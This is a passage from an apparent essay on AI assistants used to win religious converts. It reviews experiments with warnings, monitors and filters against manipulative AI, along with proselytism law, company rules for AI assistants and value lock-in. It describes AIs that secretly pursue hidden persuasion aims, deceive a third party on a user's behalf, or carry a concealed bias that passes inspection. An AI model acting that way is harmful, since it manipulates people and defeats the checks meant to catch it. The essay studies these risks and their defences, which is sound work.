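Researchers have recently tested several protective tools, though none against a long persuasion campaign by a friend's AI assistant. The simplest tool is a label saying that the user is talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know this since 2 August 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults. A chatbot shifted their views on a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

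Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points, and the researchers estimated that it reduced the shift on all 60 issues. However, it depends on the sender honestly disclosing the instructions. Anna is unlikely to do that, so Ben's assistant would have to guess them.

Ben's assistant might not need to guess very accurately. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which short warnings reduced the change in people's political views by about 48%. The general warning stated only that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present one side. In the second experiment, also revealing which side the AI would argue for didn't make the warning more effective.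 Ben's assistant could attach a general warning to every message without knowing anything about Anna's plans. But the experiments didn't test how such warnings affect honest persuasion, and the warnings might make Ben discount Carla's messages as much as Anna's.

More elaborate tools monitor the conversation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some of them used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's aim than the beliefs of people without the interface. In earlier interviews about a prototype, one person said they had felt the AI pushing them but hadn't known how until they saw the labels. The main experiment used only a manipulative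 AI, so it can't show how often the interface would have flagged an honest one as manipulative.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that barked when a separate AI detected flattery, favouritism towards a brand or other ways of steering the user. The study also counted false alarms. It had 150 participants, 30 in each of five groups. Participants without the dog followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% for those who got warnings they could dismiss. Half of the group without the dog chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings. Making people type a reply to each warning seemed to help less, and the result was not clearly different from having no dog.

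About a third of the dismissable warnings came when the researchers had not scripted any manipulation. Some unscripted manipulation may have occurred, but the researchers found it in only about 2% of a sample of these supposedly neutral turns that they checked by hand. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation.

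*LLM Wardens* (2026) tested a "warden", an AI that watches a conversation and advises the user, with 120 people. The warden reduced a manipulative AI's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three situations. In a fourth, about hiring, the reduction was 19 points and could have been due to chance. But the warden also interfered with honest advice. When an honest AI recommended the investments with the best expected return, the warden suggested that this might be manipulation and encouraged some users' existing wish to avoid the worst case. The disagreement was about how much risk to take, and disputes about how to live contain many more disagreements of that kind.

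Warnings may do little if they come after the persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which AI models steered shoppers towards sponsored books. After learning what the AI had done, the great majority still kept the book they had chosen. They may have liked it, but a convert who has made friends in a new faith would have much stronger reasons to stay than a shopper has to keep a book.

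These results are encouraging if AI persuasion is only moderately strong. In the growth model's starting case, halving the conversion rate is enough to stop the doctrine growing. If AI has made conversion ten times faster, halving the rate only lowers the doctrine's final share from 66% to 62%, and a 78% reduction lowers it to 52%. Filters would then have to prevent about 94% of conversions to stop the growth. The comparison is loose because none of the experiments measured conversions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that their disclosure may work less well as people get used to it, which matters because Ben would be hearing from Anna for a year.

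### Honest people who change their minds

Suppose Carla spends months reading about farming and concludes that people owe animals far more than she had thought. She wants to tell Ben. The evidence available to Ben's AI assistant is that a friend has suddenly adopted a new moral view and is keen to discuss it. That evidence would be the same if another AI had converted her.

Dai foresaw this problem with his own design for a filter. If he changed his mind in a way the AI models hadn't predicted, his assistant might tell him that raising the subject would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him and could get him blocked, so he might keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on people's own reasoning.

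If attacks were uncommon, most of the people stopped by even a fairly accurate filter would be honest. Suppose 1,000 friends each want to discuss an unexpected change of mind with Ben, and AI campaigns caused 50 of those changes. The dismissable version of the dog detected about 87% of the scripted manipulation and barked at about 23% of the other messages. A filter with those rates would stop about 44 of the 50 compromised friends and about 215 of the 950 honest ones, so roughly five out of every six people it stopped would be honest.

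Warnings would do less harm than blocking, since Ben could still read the message. But he could also come to distrust anyone who had changed their mind. A reader of Christiano's essay on decoupling worried that people might become unable to tell whether others were deliberating in good faith. In that case, small communities of people who trusted each other could still reflect together, but they couldn't pass on what they learned, because outsiders would suspect manipulation.

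Dai thought that early mistakes in the filters could become permanent, because people would need to work together to improve them, and anyone who proposed a change might be trying to make an attack easier. If Carla told Ben that his filter was too strict about new moral ideas, he would have trouble telling whether she was right or the people who had converted her were trying to reach him.

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a pessimistic scenario in which a short video can overwhelm a person's judgment, so people need filters to stay sane, and ideological groups become almost completely isolated from each other. Defending themselves would have turned these groups into the "clades" Barnes feared. Nothing tested so far is close to that persuasive, but people might isolate themselves out of fear even if the danger were much smaller.

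Barnes also suggested a tool that would rewrite text or video to remove the charisma and powerful rhetoric but keep the content, so that Ben could read Anna's case as a plain summary. This would help if people were persuaded mainly by charm. But in the British experiments, facts and evidence were the most persuasive thing an AI could offer, and a plain summary would keep them. The summary would also lack anything Anna's assistant had left out, unless Ben's assistant found it.

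### Filters that keep members in

Anna's fellow believers have assistants too, and can use these to screen out people who might draw them away from their faith. They may think a filter should stop a message from Carla that weakens someone's faith. An intent-aligned filter would block the message if they asked, whether or not it was honest.

Many people would probably want such a filter, especially for their children. Barnes notes that in 2016 about 40% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other political party. She also expected personalised AI tutors to give parents much more control over what their children learn than choosing a school does now. A doctrine could include a rule that members use the filter, and those who refused would stand out.

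Dai expected competition for status to push people in this direction. Many groups reward loyalty, so a member who asked an AI to strengthen their faith might gain standing, and others would copy them to avoid falling behind. The researcher he was debating agreed that people would ask AI to help them win status, but didn't expect most of them to make themselves unable to change their minds, because groups change what they reward, and a member with fixed beliefs would then lose standing.

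Filters that protect members and outsiders equally may slow the doctrine's growth without reducing its final size. In the growth model's starting case, if filters halve both conversions and departures, the doctrine still reaches 30% of the population but takes twice as long. If members' filters prevent three quarters of departures and outsiders' filters prevent half of conversions, it reaches 50%.

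In practice, filters probably wouldn't reduce departures by nearly that much. Americans who left their childhood religion mostly said they had stopped believing or drifted away, and a filter that blocks outside arguments does little about boredom or private doubt. But the assistant that runs the filter could also encourage members every day, which might help with both.

Barnes's hopeful scenario relies on filters that don't belong to any one ideology. Independent groups set standards for truthful AI, and most people use a browser extension that removes content unless it comes from a certified human or a certified truthful AI. On disputed questions, the certified AIs mostly report what different groups say, so most people are fairly happy with them. But a group that feared losing members would have little reason to adopt such a filter, because the certified AIs would tell its members what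 the group's critics say.

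## Can modest views keep up, by imitation or by agreement?

Instead of relying on Ben's filter, Carla could tell her own assistant to win people over, as Anna did, or propose a truce in which nobody uses AI to convert anyone.

### Copying the method

The case for copying Anna rests on an idea from Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which considers a contest between humans and an AI with different goals. The assumption is that whatever the AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that its owners can decide later what to use it for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the idea in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, with a utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips. Both need resources, so the utilitarian can do everything the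 AI does until the end, when they use those resources for their different goals.

Suppose Dan cares most about preventing famines over the next thousand years. His view gives him no duty to convert anyone. But if everyone who holds it wins one convert a year, one person becomes more than a thousand in ten years. Together they could prevent far more famines than Dan could alone, so he has a practical reason to seek converts, which Anna does out of duty. Anyone who cares about how the future goes has the same reason.

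In the growth model, copying can stop one view from taking over even if only some people do it. Suppose Anna's view has 1% of the population, and half of everyone else starts recruiting as hard as she does, each for their own view. Her view and the copiers' views grow at the same rate, and hers ends up with about 2% of the population. If only one in a hundred of the others copied her, it would end up with about half. Either way, views whose holders recruit very little shrink towards nothing, so copying protects only the views whose holders do it.

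### Three views that might try

Anna wants converts for their own sake, so she is already using the method. She has a small advantage over Dan, because he has to stop recruiting at some point and work on famines. If he spends a tenth of his effort on that, Anna's view gains on his by about 10% a year. Starting at a fiftieth of the size, it would catch up in about 39 years. Carlsmith's extreme version is a "locust", a value system whose only goal is to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. It can burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which would make no sense to anyone with another use for the galaxy.

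Dan could put off the famine work until his view is safe from competitors. But people would starve in the meantime, and the members of his movement might forget why they were recruiting. Carlsmith points out that agents may gain an advantage by starting to value useful things for their own sake. After twenty years, the senior people in Dan's movement would probably be its best recruiters, and they might always have a good reason to keep recruiting and put off the famine work for another year.

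Copying is also harder with converts than with money. A dollar that Dan raises by Anna's methods buys as much grain as any other dollar, but converts are useful to him only if they believe roughly what he believes. If a careful argument about grain reserves wins few people and a slogan about greedy foreigners wins many, Dan can build his movement faster with the slogan, but its members will be people who dislike foreigners and have no opinion about grain reserves. Carlsmith lists this as one way the assumption could fail, since some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.

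Carla's problem is more basic. She thinks it is wrong to press values on people, so she can't tell her assistant to spend a year working on Ben without doing what she objects to. She could decide that this one value matters enough to justify pressing it, but Anna justifies her own actions the same way. Carla can still publish her reasons, answer Ben if he asks, and vote for laws that protect people from pressure. These methods have sometimes worked well. Most countries' constitutions now promise some form of religious freedom, although few people have gone door to door to promote it. But these methods all depend on people coming to Carla or reading what she wrote, while Anna's assistant approaches people who haven't asked.

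Doubt reduces effort even in people who have no objection to recruiting. Suppose a convert does as much good if the view is right as harm if it is wrong. Someone who is 95% sure of the view expects 0.95 − 0.05, or 90%, of the full benefit from each convert. Someone who is 60% sure expects only 20%. If their effort is proportional to the benefit they expect, the doubter makes less than a quarter as much effort. Doubters could recruit people to something they are surer of, such as hearing both sides before joining anything, but it's hard to make that sound as urgent as a warning about hell.

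Dai and Christiano disagreed about a related point in the comments on Christiano's essay. Christiano had suggested that people who care less about the long term would have a smaller share in shaping it. Dai thought this was too glib, because these people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more. He also argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially when other AIs are ready to exploit those mistakes. Carla's assistant could have this disadvantage, since it won't recruit for her if she never asks.

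Christiano replied that he had a broader kind of request in mind, such as gaining influence that the user can later use to get what she wants. He also meant the user's preferences on reflection, not just what she says. If Carla has never thought about recruiting, a good assistant might therefore point out what she loses by staying silent. But if she has thought about it and still believes it's wrong, the assistant would be overruling her by recruiting in her name.

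### Traditions that copied missionaries

Some traditions that had made little effort to convert outsiders changed their approach when missionaries arrived. Buddhists in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, responded to Protestant missions in the late nineteenth century with a printed catechism, Sunday schools and a Young Men's Buddhist Association modelled on the YMCA. In India, the Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, turned a purification rite, shuddhi, into a way of admitting converts. In the 1920s it used the rite to bring in large groups of Malkana Rajputs, Muslims who had kept many Hindu customs.

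Muslim organisations answered with their own preaching campaigns, and in 1926 a Muslim gunman killed Swami Shraddhananda, the best-known leader of the shuddhi campaign. Copying didn't take long, and it made relations between Hindus and Muslims worse. It is harder to tell whether copying was necessary, because Hindus and Buddhists were large majorities in these countries and might have stayed so anyway. Neither Hinduism nor Buddhism became mainly a missionary religion, so a tradition can copy part of the method without changing completely.

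### Assadi's three conditions

If everyone copied Anna, people would spend a lot of effort cancelling out each other's persuasion. Dan would be glad to stop if the others did. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks more generally what could keep competition from leading to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. In his main historical example, early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to beat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory.

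Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders. If it can't be avoided without at least one of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He doesn't argue for particular numbers. Someone who put each of the three factors at 70% would get 34%, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Someone who put each at 40% would get about 6%.

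**World government.** A world government could ban AI conversion campaigns, but to enforce the ban it would have to read private messages or control the assistants that write them. It would also be a tempting target, because whoever converted its leaders would not need to convert anyone else. Assadi notes that some medieval Christians, early Muslims and twentieth-century Marxist-Leninists hoped to unite the world in a single state based on their beliefs. A proselytizing view could therefore create the world government, which would then be unlikely to protect Carla.

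**Multilateral coordination.** People can also manage a contest without a ruler. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit licences and divide the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably easier because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. A persuasion truce is much harder to police because other people can't easily see Anna's messages to Ben.

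Assadi discusses technology that might help, such as reliable lie detection, money held in escrow that a party loses if it breaks the agreement, and jointly built robots that enforce treaties. Believers could put down money against a promise not to use AI for recruiting, but someone would still have to detect cheating, and inspecting the software might not reveal it. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write code for checking dismantled nuclear warheads. The code had to look honest to expert judges while secretly letting one side cheat. The winner's program could identify an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead. Similarly, an assistant that both sides had inspected might have a hidden preference for one doctrine.

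**Defensive advantage.** Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. For values, the equivalent would be a community that can ignore other people's recruiting without losing members. Good filters or a strong family tradition might make that possible. But defence only preserves the members a view already has. If half the population belongs to no well-defended community, recruiters will compete for that group, and Carla's friends are more likely than Anna's to be in that group.

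### Who would sign a truce

Carlsmith distinguishes arms races from locusts, two situations that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides may end up worse off than if they had agreed to stop, so both have a reason to want an agreement. With locusts, one side likes what the other wants to prevent, so they have no deal to make. Dan and a rival who cares most about clean rivers are in an arms race, because Dan would rather spend his time on famines, and his rival on rivers, than on winning each other's followers.

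Anna is somewhere in between. If she believes that people outside the faith will burn in hell, she'll expect each year of a truce to send more people there, and she won't agree to one in exchange for less work. But unlike a locust, she cares how many converts she ends up with, and she may expect few if everyone fights back. If she expected to end up with 2% of the population, an agreement that let her keep 5% would be an improvement.

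That agreement would be hard to maintain. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the stronger would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country would then be even stronger and could demand more. Anna's side could do the same, since 5% of the population can recruit more people than 2% can.

A truce also lets anyone who doesn't sign recruit without competition. If 99% of people stop recruiting and the other 1% continue at the rate Anna reached with AI, that 1% will grow to half the population in less than five years.

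### When churches agree not to poach

Churches have tried both dividing up territory and promising to leave each other's members alone. In 1901, several American Protestant missions in the Philippines divided the islands among themselves, an arrangement known as comity. Methodists took much of northern Luzon, and Baptists took parts of the Visayas. The arrangement resembled the division of fishing spots at Alanya, and it stopped the missions from wasting money competing with each other.

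The agreement didn't reduce the number of people missionaries tried to convert. Most Filipinos were Catholic, and the Catholic Church was not a party to the agreement. The Seventh-day Adventists, who rejected comity on principle, worked wherever they liked. As people moved to the cities and new missions arrived, the boundaries gradually stopped mattering.

Catholic and Orthodox leaders have gone further in writing. In the Balamand declaration of 1993, a joint commission of theologians rejected efforts to win members from each other's churches. In 2016, Pope Francis and Patriarch Kirill of Moscow jointly declared that the Christian mission excludes any form of proselytism between them. But in 2002, when the Vatican raised its four administrative districts in Russia to full dioceses, the Moscow Patriarchate accused it of seeking converts among the Orthodox. The two churches had not fully agreed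 on what counted as proselytism.

The churches also gave up relatively little by making these promises. Catholics accept Orthodox sacraments as valid, so a Catholic can leave an Orthodox neighbour alone without thinking the neighbour is lost. Anna would be giving up much more, because she believes that Ben needs her doctrine. Churches that want converts from each other, or from other religions, have mostly agreed only on methods. In 2011 the Vatican, the World Council of Churches and the World Evangelical Alliance, which between them represent most of the world's Christians, published joint recommendations against deception, coercion and material inducements. The three organisations kept the duty to spread the gospel and set up no way to punish anyone who ignored the advice.

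### When states restrict missionaries

Greece tried banning some kinds of religious persuasion. Under a law that the Metaxas dictatorship introduced in 1938 and amended a year later, it was a crime to try to undermine the beliefs of someone of a different religion by means that included inducements, fraud and taking advantage of a person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". Anna's plan relies on Ben's trust, so it might well have been a crime under this law.

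The best-known case began in Crete in March 1986, when Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, and his wife visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor. They talked to her for about fifteen minutes, and the cantor called the police. She later testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs. The trial court still convicted both visitors, citing their "judicious, skilful explanations" of the Bible. An appeal court acquitted Kokkinakis's wife but upheld his conviction, finding that the cantor's wife didn't know enough doctrine to challenge what he said.

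In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism had violated his freedom of religion. The Court distinguished bearing Christian witness, which it considered legitimate, from improper proselytism, which might involve offering material advantages, putting pressure on people in distress, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had repeated the wording of the law without showing that Kokkinakis had used improper means. But the Court left the law in place and declined to give a general definition of improper proselytism.

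Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, the Court applied the distinction to three Pentecostal air force officers. It accepted their punishment for trying to convert airmen under their command, who might find it hard to end a conversation with a superior, but not for trying to convert civilians. By that standard Anna is probably safe, because Ben can stop replying whenever he likes. An assistant that knows Ben better than any missionary could is skilled at persuading him but has no power over him, and the Court has looked for power over the listener more than for skill at persuasion.

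The Greek law exposed the Witnesses to a lot of harassment but did little to stop them. By Kokkinakis's figures, which the government didn't dispute, police arrested 4,400 Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208, about one in twenty. Kokkinakis himself had been arrested more than sixty times since becoming a Witness in 1936. Yet by the early 1990s Greece had between 25,000 and 70,000 Witnesses. Since 1975 the constitution had protected every known religion from proselytism, but the government's representative couldn't give an example of a case that protected anyone except the Orthodox. Montgomery (2011), in *Greek opposition to evangelism*, argues that the law caused serious problems for missionary work, though he isn't a neutral observer, since he had fought it in court.

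Other countries have used such laws in similar ways. Since 2016, Russia has allowed only people authorised by a religious group to do missionary work, and has largely banned it in private homes. Protestants and other minorities have faced many of the prosecutions, and the Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses in 2017. Several Indian states punish conversion by force, fraud or inducement, and police have often used these laws against Christians and Muslims. In Uttar Pradesh, returning to one's immediately previous religion doesn't count as conversion.

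A law against conversion therefore tends to protect whichever religion has the most influence with the police. That may slow the growth of a new proselytizing view, but the protected religion may itself have grown by proselytizing. The Greek law, for example, protected a church whose missionaries had once converted much of eastern Europe.

### The rules for assistants

A few companies run the assistants that most people use, so rules for those assistants could achieve more than a truce among millions of believers could. But most existing rules concern an AI that tries to influence its own user. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the models never to steer users toward the models' own agenda. That rule doesn't cover Anna's assistant, which has no agenda of its own and is trying to influence Ben rather than Anna.

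OpenAI also tells its models not to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, though it allows general political persuasion. This rule is closer to Ben's case, but it wouldn't apply if the doctrine is religious. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people. That covers Anna if her assistant lies to Ben, but probably not if it honestly chooses the arguments most likely to persuade him.

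Anthropic drew a similar line in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It doesn't count a requested persuasive essay as a lie, but it expects Claude not to deceive or harm third parties, such as Ben, on a user's behalf. Claude could presumably help Anna write an honest letter about her faith, but it would have more reason to refuse if she asked it to pretend to be her for a year.

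Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is legally binding, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to show that joining a religion had harmed Ben, particularly if he was happy with it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on users, so it would apply to the company behind the assistant, and perhaps to Anna's church, but hardly to Anna.

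| Rule | Who must follow it | Honest messages that Anna reads and sends | Deceiving Ben on Anna's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec and usage policies | OpenAI's models and customers | Probably allowed, with limits on targeted political messages | Forbidden |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude models | Probably allowed | Claude should refuse |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Companies and professional users | Allowed | Forbidden only if significant harm is likely |
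| The Greek law of 1938 | Everyone in Greece | Possibly a crime, because Ben trusts her | A crime |

Only the Greek law clearly applies to Anna herself if her campaign is honest, and it could also apply to almost anyone who discusses religion with a friend. The companies' rules deliberately permit honest persuasion, because a person who wants help explaining her faith is doing nothing wrong. They also apply to one conversation at a time, but a million users could each ask for one acceptable letter, and the effect on cultural selection would come from all the letters together.

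### The right to convince a neighbour

The objections to stricter rules are strong, and the judges in *Kokkinakis* set out several. The Court held that freedom of religion includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour. Without that right, the freedom to change religion would probably have little practical effect, since few people can adopt a view that nobody is allowed to explain to them. A rule that stops Anna from writing to Ben could therefore harm him too, because he might have been glad to hear from her.

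Judge Pettiti agreed that Greece had violated the applicant's rights, but thought the Court should have condemned the law itself. He argued that trying to convert people does not in itself violate their freedom. He objected to letting the state decide whose mind is weak enough to need protection, which he thought could become dangerous under an authoritarian government. He believed ordinary laws against fraud, coercion and injury could deal with the real abuses.

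Judge Valticos, who dissented, took a position much closer to Carla's. He thought freedom of religion gives people the right to practise their faith but not to try persistently to change someone else's. He warned that faith can be blind and that overzealous efforts to spread it have ended in inquisitions. But his description of the facts suggests how such a standard might work in practice. He called Kokkinakis a cunning purveyor of a faith and the cantor's wife a naïve and ideal victim, although she had told the court that her beliefs hadn't changed.

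Restrictions can also stop people from spreading moral improvements. In 1835 American abolitionists used cheap new steam presses to print well over 100,000 pamphlets and newspapers, which they mailed to people in the South, most of whom had not asked for them. A mob in Charleston burned the mail, and the Postmaster General let southern postmasters refuse to deliver it. A rule against zealous people using new technology to recruit others would have applied to the abolitionists and helped slaveholders. Nobody has found a rule based only on how hard people try to persuade that would stop Anna but spare the abolitionists.

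These objections are weaker against rules that restrict automated delivery regardless of what the message says. A 1991 US law bans most automated calls to mobile phones without consent, whatever the calls are about. Political consultants challenged the law because it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the exemption and left the ban in place. In 2024 the federal regulator confirmed that the restrictions also cover AI-generated voices.

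A similar rule for assistants might let them draft personal messages but require a human to read and send each one. It would apply equally to Anna, Carla and the abolitionists, and nobody would have to decide which doctrines are true or which listeners are naïve. It would also restore part of the limit that AI removed. If the rule meant that Anna got five conversations from an hour of her time instead of ten, her view would take about nine years to grow from 1% of the population to half, instead of less than five. It would still grow five times as fast as it would without AI.

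The rule would be a nuisance for people who rely on an assistant because of a disability or because they write in a second language. Anna could click "send" without reading the message, and a company could check whether she had opened it but not whether she had thought about it. She could also avoid company checks entirely by running a model on her own computer.

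## Could selection finish before moral reflection does, and then become permanent?

Even if no filter, truce or rule holds Anna's doctrine back and most people believe it in twenty years, they could still stop believing it later. More people have left Christianity than joined it in recent decades, and in the growth model a view's final share depends on rates that can change. The doctrine that settles at 30% of the population when a fifth of its members leave each year would die out if more than 35% left each year. A change that later events can undo is drift, and the sixth premise requires a more lasting one.

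### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most careful definition of global value lock-in, in *AGI and Lock-in*. It happens at a particular time if powerful actors might end up with many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The lock-in doesn't have to last for ever, but they have in mind at least millions of years.

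This definition is about powerful actors, so the number of believers matters only indirectly. Anna's doctrine could win over 80% of humanity and still not be locked in, if the people who control armies and advanced AI believed something else. It could also be locked in with far fewer believers if those people supported it. Christians were perhaps a tenth of the Roman Empire's population shortly before Constantine gave them the support of the state.

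The definition is also about what people will do, not what they are able to do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on whose abilities count. If someone creates beings that dislike a certain change, those beings may be able to make it and still never do so. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition treats a rash decision the same as the settled opinion of a society that has thought for centuries and is open to thinking further. Lock-in is therefore not bad by definition, but it would be bad in Anna's case because people would have stopped changing their minds before they had thought enough.

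### From converts to permanent members

Rulers have long wanted to make their values permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except the Aten, or sun disc, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues say such projects usually fail because foreigners intervene, leaders die, subjects rebel, or new technology favours new values, as printing favoured Protestantism.

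The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes of change. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Four of the mechanisms he describes are relevant to Anna's doctrine.

A government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, make every military and police robot obey it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. If anyone suspected that the working copies had changed, they could load the original and ask it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, about the US Constitution. Finnveden and colleagues add that many copies could vote. If three copies each misjudge a question 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

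**Long lives.** MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But ageing may have done less to end dictatorships than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

MacAskill thinks most future minds will probably be AIs, and that their makers will choose what those AIs want. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. About 54% of Americans who grow up as Latter-day Saints still identify with the church as adults. A church whose members could design their children's beliefs might keep nearly all of those children.

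MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to modify himself to be completely certain that his religion is true, so that no new evidence could rationally change his mind. A political extremist might do the same to prove his loyalty. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists. Some changes would also be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep having that wish.

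These mechanisms could help a doctrine one after another. Anna's assistant converts Ben, and then his own assistant encourages him every day, which makes him less likely to leave. Later, when the technology exists, his friends in the faith suggest that he make his belief permanent. He has a good reason to agree if he thinks people who lose their faith go to hell. Carla has no such reason, because she thinks people should find their own way, including the person she'll be in ten years.

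Selection would then favour views whose holders are willing to give up the ability to change their minds. The effect could be large even if few people did this in any one year. Suppose 20% of members leave each year and 5% make their belief permanent. One convert in five would then become permanent instead of leaving, and the number of permanent members would only grow. Once nobody leaves, the conversion rate affects only how long the growth takes. Suppose 30% of people are out of reach and a doctrine makes 0.05 converts per member per year. It could not grow if a fifth of its members left annually. If nobody left, it would eventually reach 70% of the population, though growing from 1% to 35% would take about 120 years.

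None of this technology has to be ready at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can keep itself in power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A church could similarly use coaching and filters to keep its members until better methods arrived. So the outcome could become irreversible well before anyone is able to fix a belief permanently.

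Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. They are less sure that an AGI's goals would never shift as it learned, since copying data accurately doesn't prevent changes that come from thinking about the data. Having copies of the AGI vote doesn't help much, because they are nearly identical and an argument that wrongly persuades one will probably persuade the others. Their extreme remedy is to keep the AGI away from any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. An institution that locked in Anna's doctrine this way would have to end moral reflection to protect it.

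### Three dates

Whether zeal determines which values become permanent depends on when the doctrine spreads, when lock-in technology arrives, and when people finish the most important part of their moral reflection.

| Order of events | What probably becomes permanent |
|---|---|
| Lock-in technology arrives before the doctrine has spread | The values of whoever is powerful then, zealous or not |
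| The doctrine spreads, then lock-in technology arrives, and reflection is unfinished | The doctrine, or several like it |
| Reflection finishes first | Whatever people concluded |

The argument about AI persuasion depends on the case in the middle row. If lock-in technology came very soon, the danger would be much more like ordinary dictatorship, and Anna's letters to Ben would hardly matter.

In 2025, MacAskill cited Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. By July 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system was October 2032. These are crowd forecasts, and people define AGI in different ways. Finnveden and colleagues note that AGI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. MacAskill expects AGI to compress the development of many later inventions into years or decades.

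A view held by 1% of the population in late 2026 needs a net conversion advantage of about 0.77 a year to reach half by late 2032, or about 0.24 if it has until 2045. Anna's illustrative advantage was 0.1 without AI and nearly 1 with it. A view that already has 30% of the population needs only about 0.14 to reach half by 2032, so the large religions that seek converts are in a far better position than a new sect. But limited attention could make 2032 impossible for a view that starts at 1%. If people reconsider their views once a decade on average, it would need nearly seven years to reach half, even if every message promoted it.

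Reflection is probably much slower than the other two. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes MacAskill's proposal for a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend "many centuries" on what matters before doing anything irreversible. Christiano thinks humanity could invent nearly all major technologies within 50 to 100 years, and perhaps much sooner. Yet the moral change he trusts most involves people talking, slowly refining their norms and raising new generations. AI might speed this up by finding better arguments and correcting factual errors, but it can't easily speed up the part that depends on new generations.

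Kokotajlo doubted that ideas can adapt as fast as technology changes. If he was right, selection might never finish. People might still be at risk, because an existing doctrine can spread long before a better-adapted one evolves. Lock-in technology would then make permanent whichever doctrines happened to be ahead.

AI could also speed up the evolution of ideas. Religious doctrines used to change through accidents and disputes, and their founders rarely lived to see which versions succeeded. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could search aggressively for ideas that spread well, perhaps enough to overwhelm the processes that correct errors. Anna's church could test a thousand versions of its message in a month. It would quickly learn which ones won agreement, but would still need years to learn which ones kept members.

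Drift in values might slow down and stop even without any special technology. In his reply to Kokotajlo, Christiano suggested treating changes in values as potentially irreversible, because people who have the new values won't want to reverse them. He expected more and more agents to shape the future deliberately, which could eventually bring the rate of drift to zero. That might take so long that the effects of today's changes disappear first.

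### Compete now, reflect later

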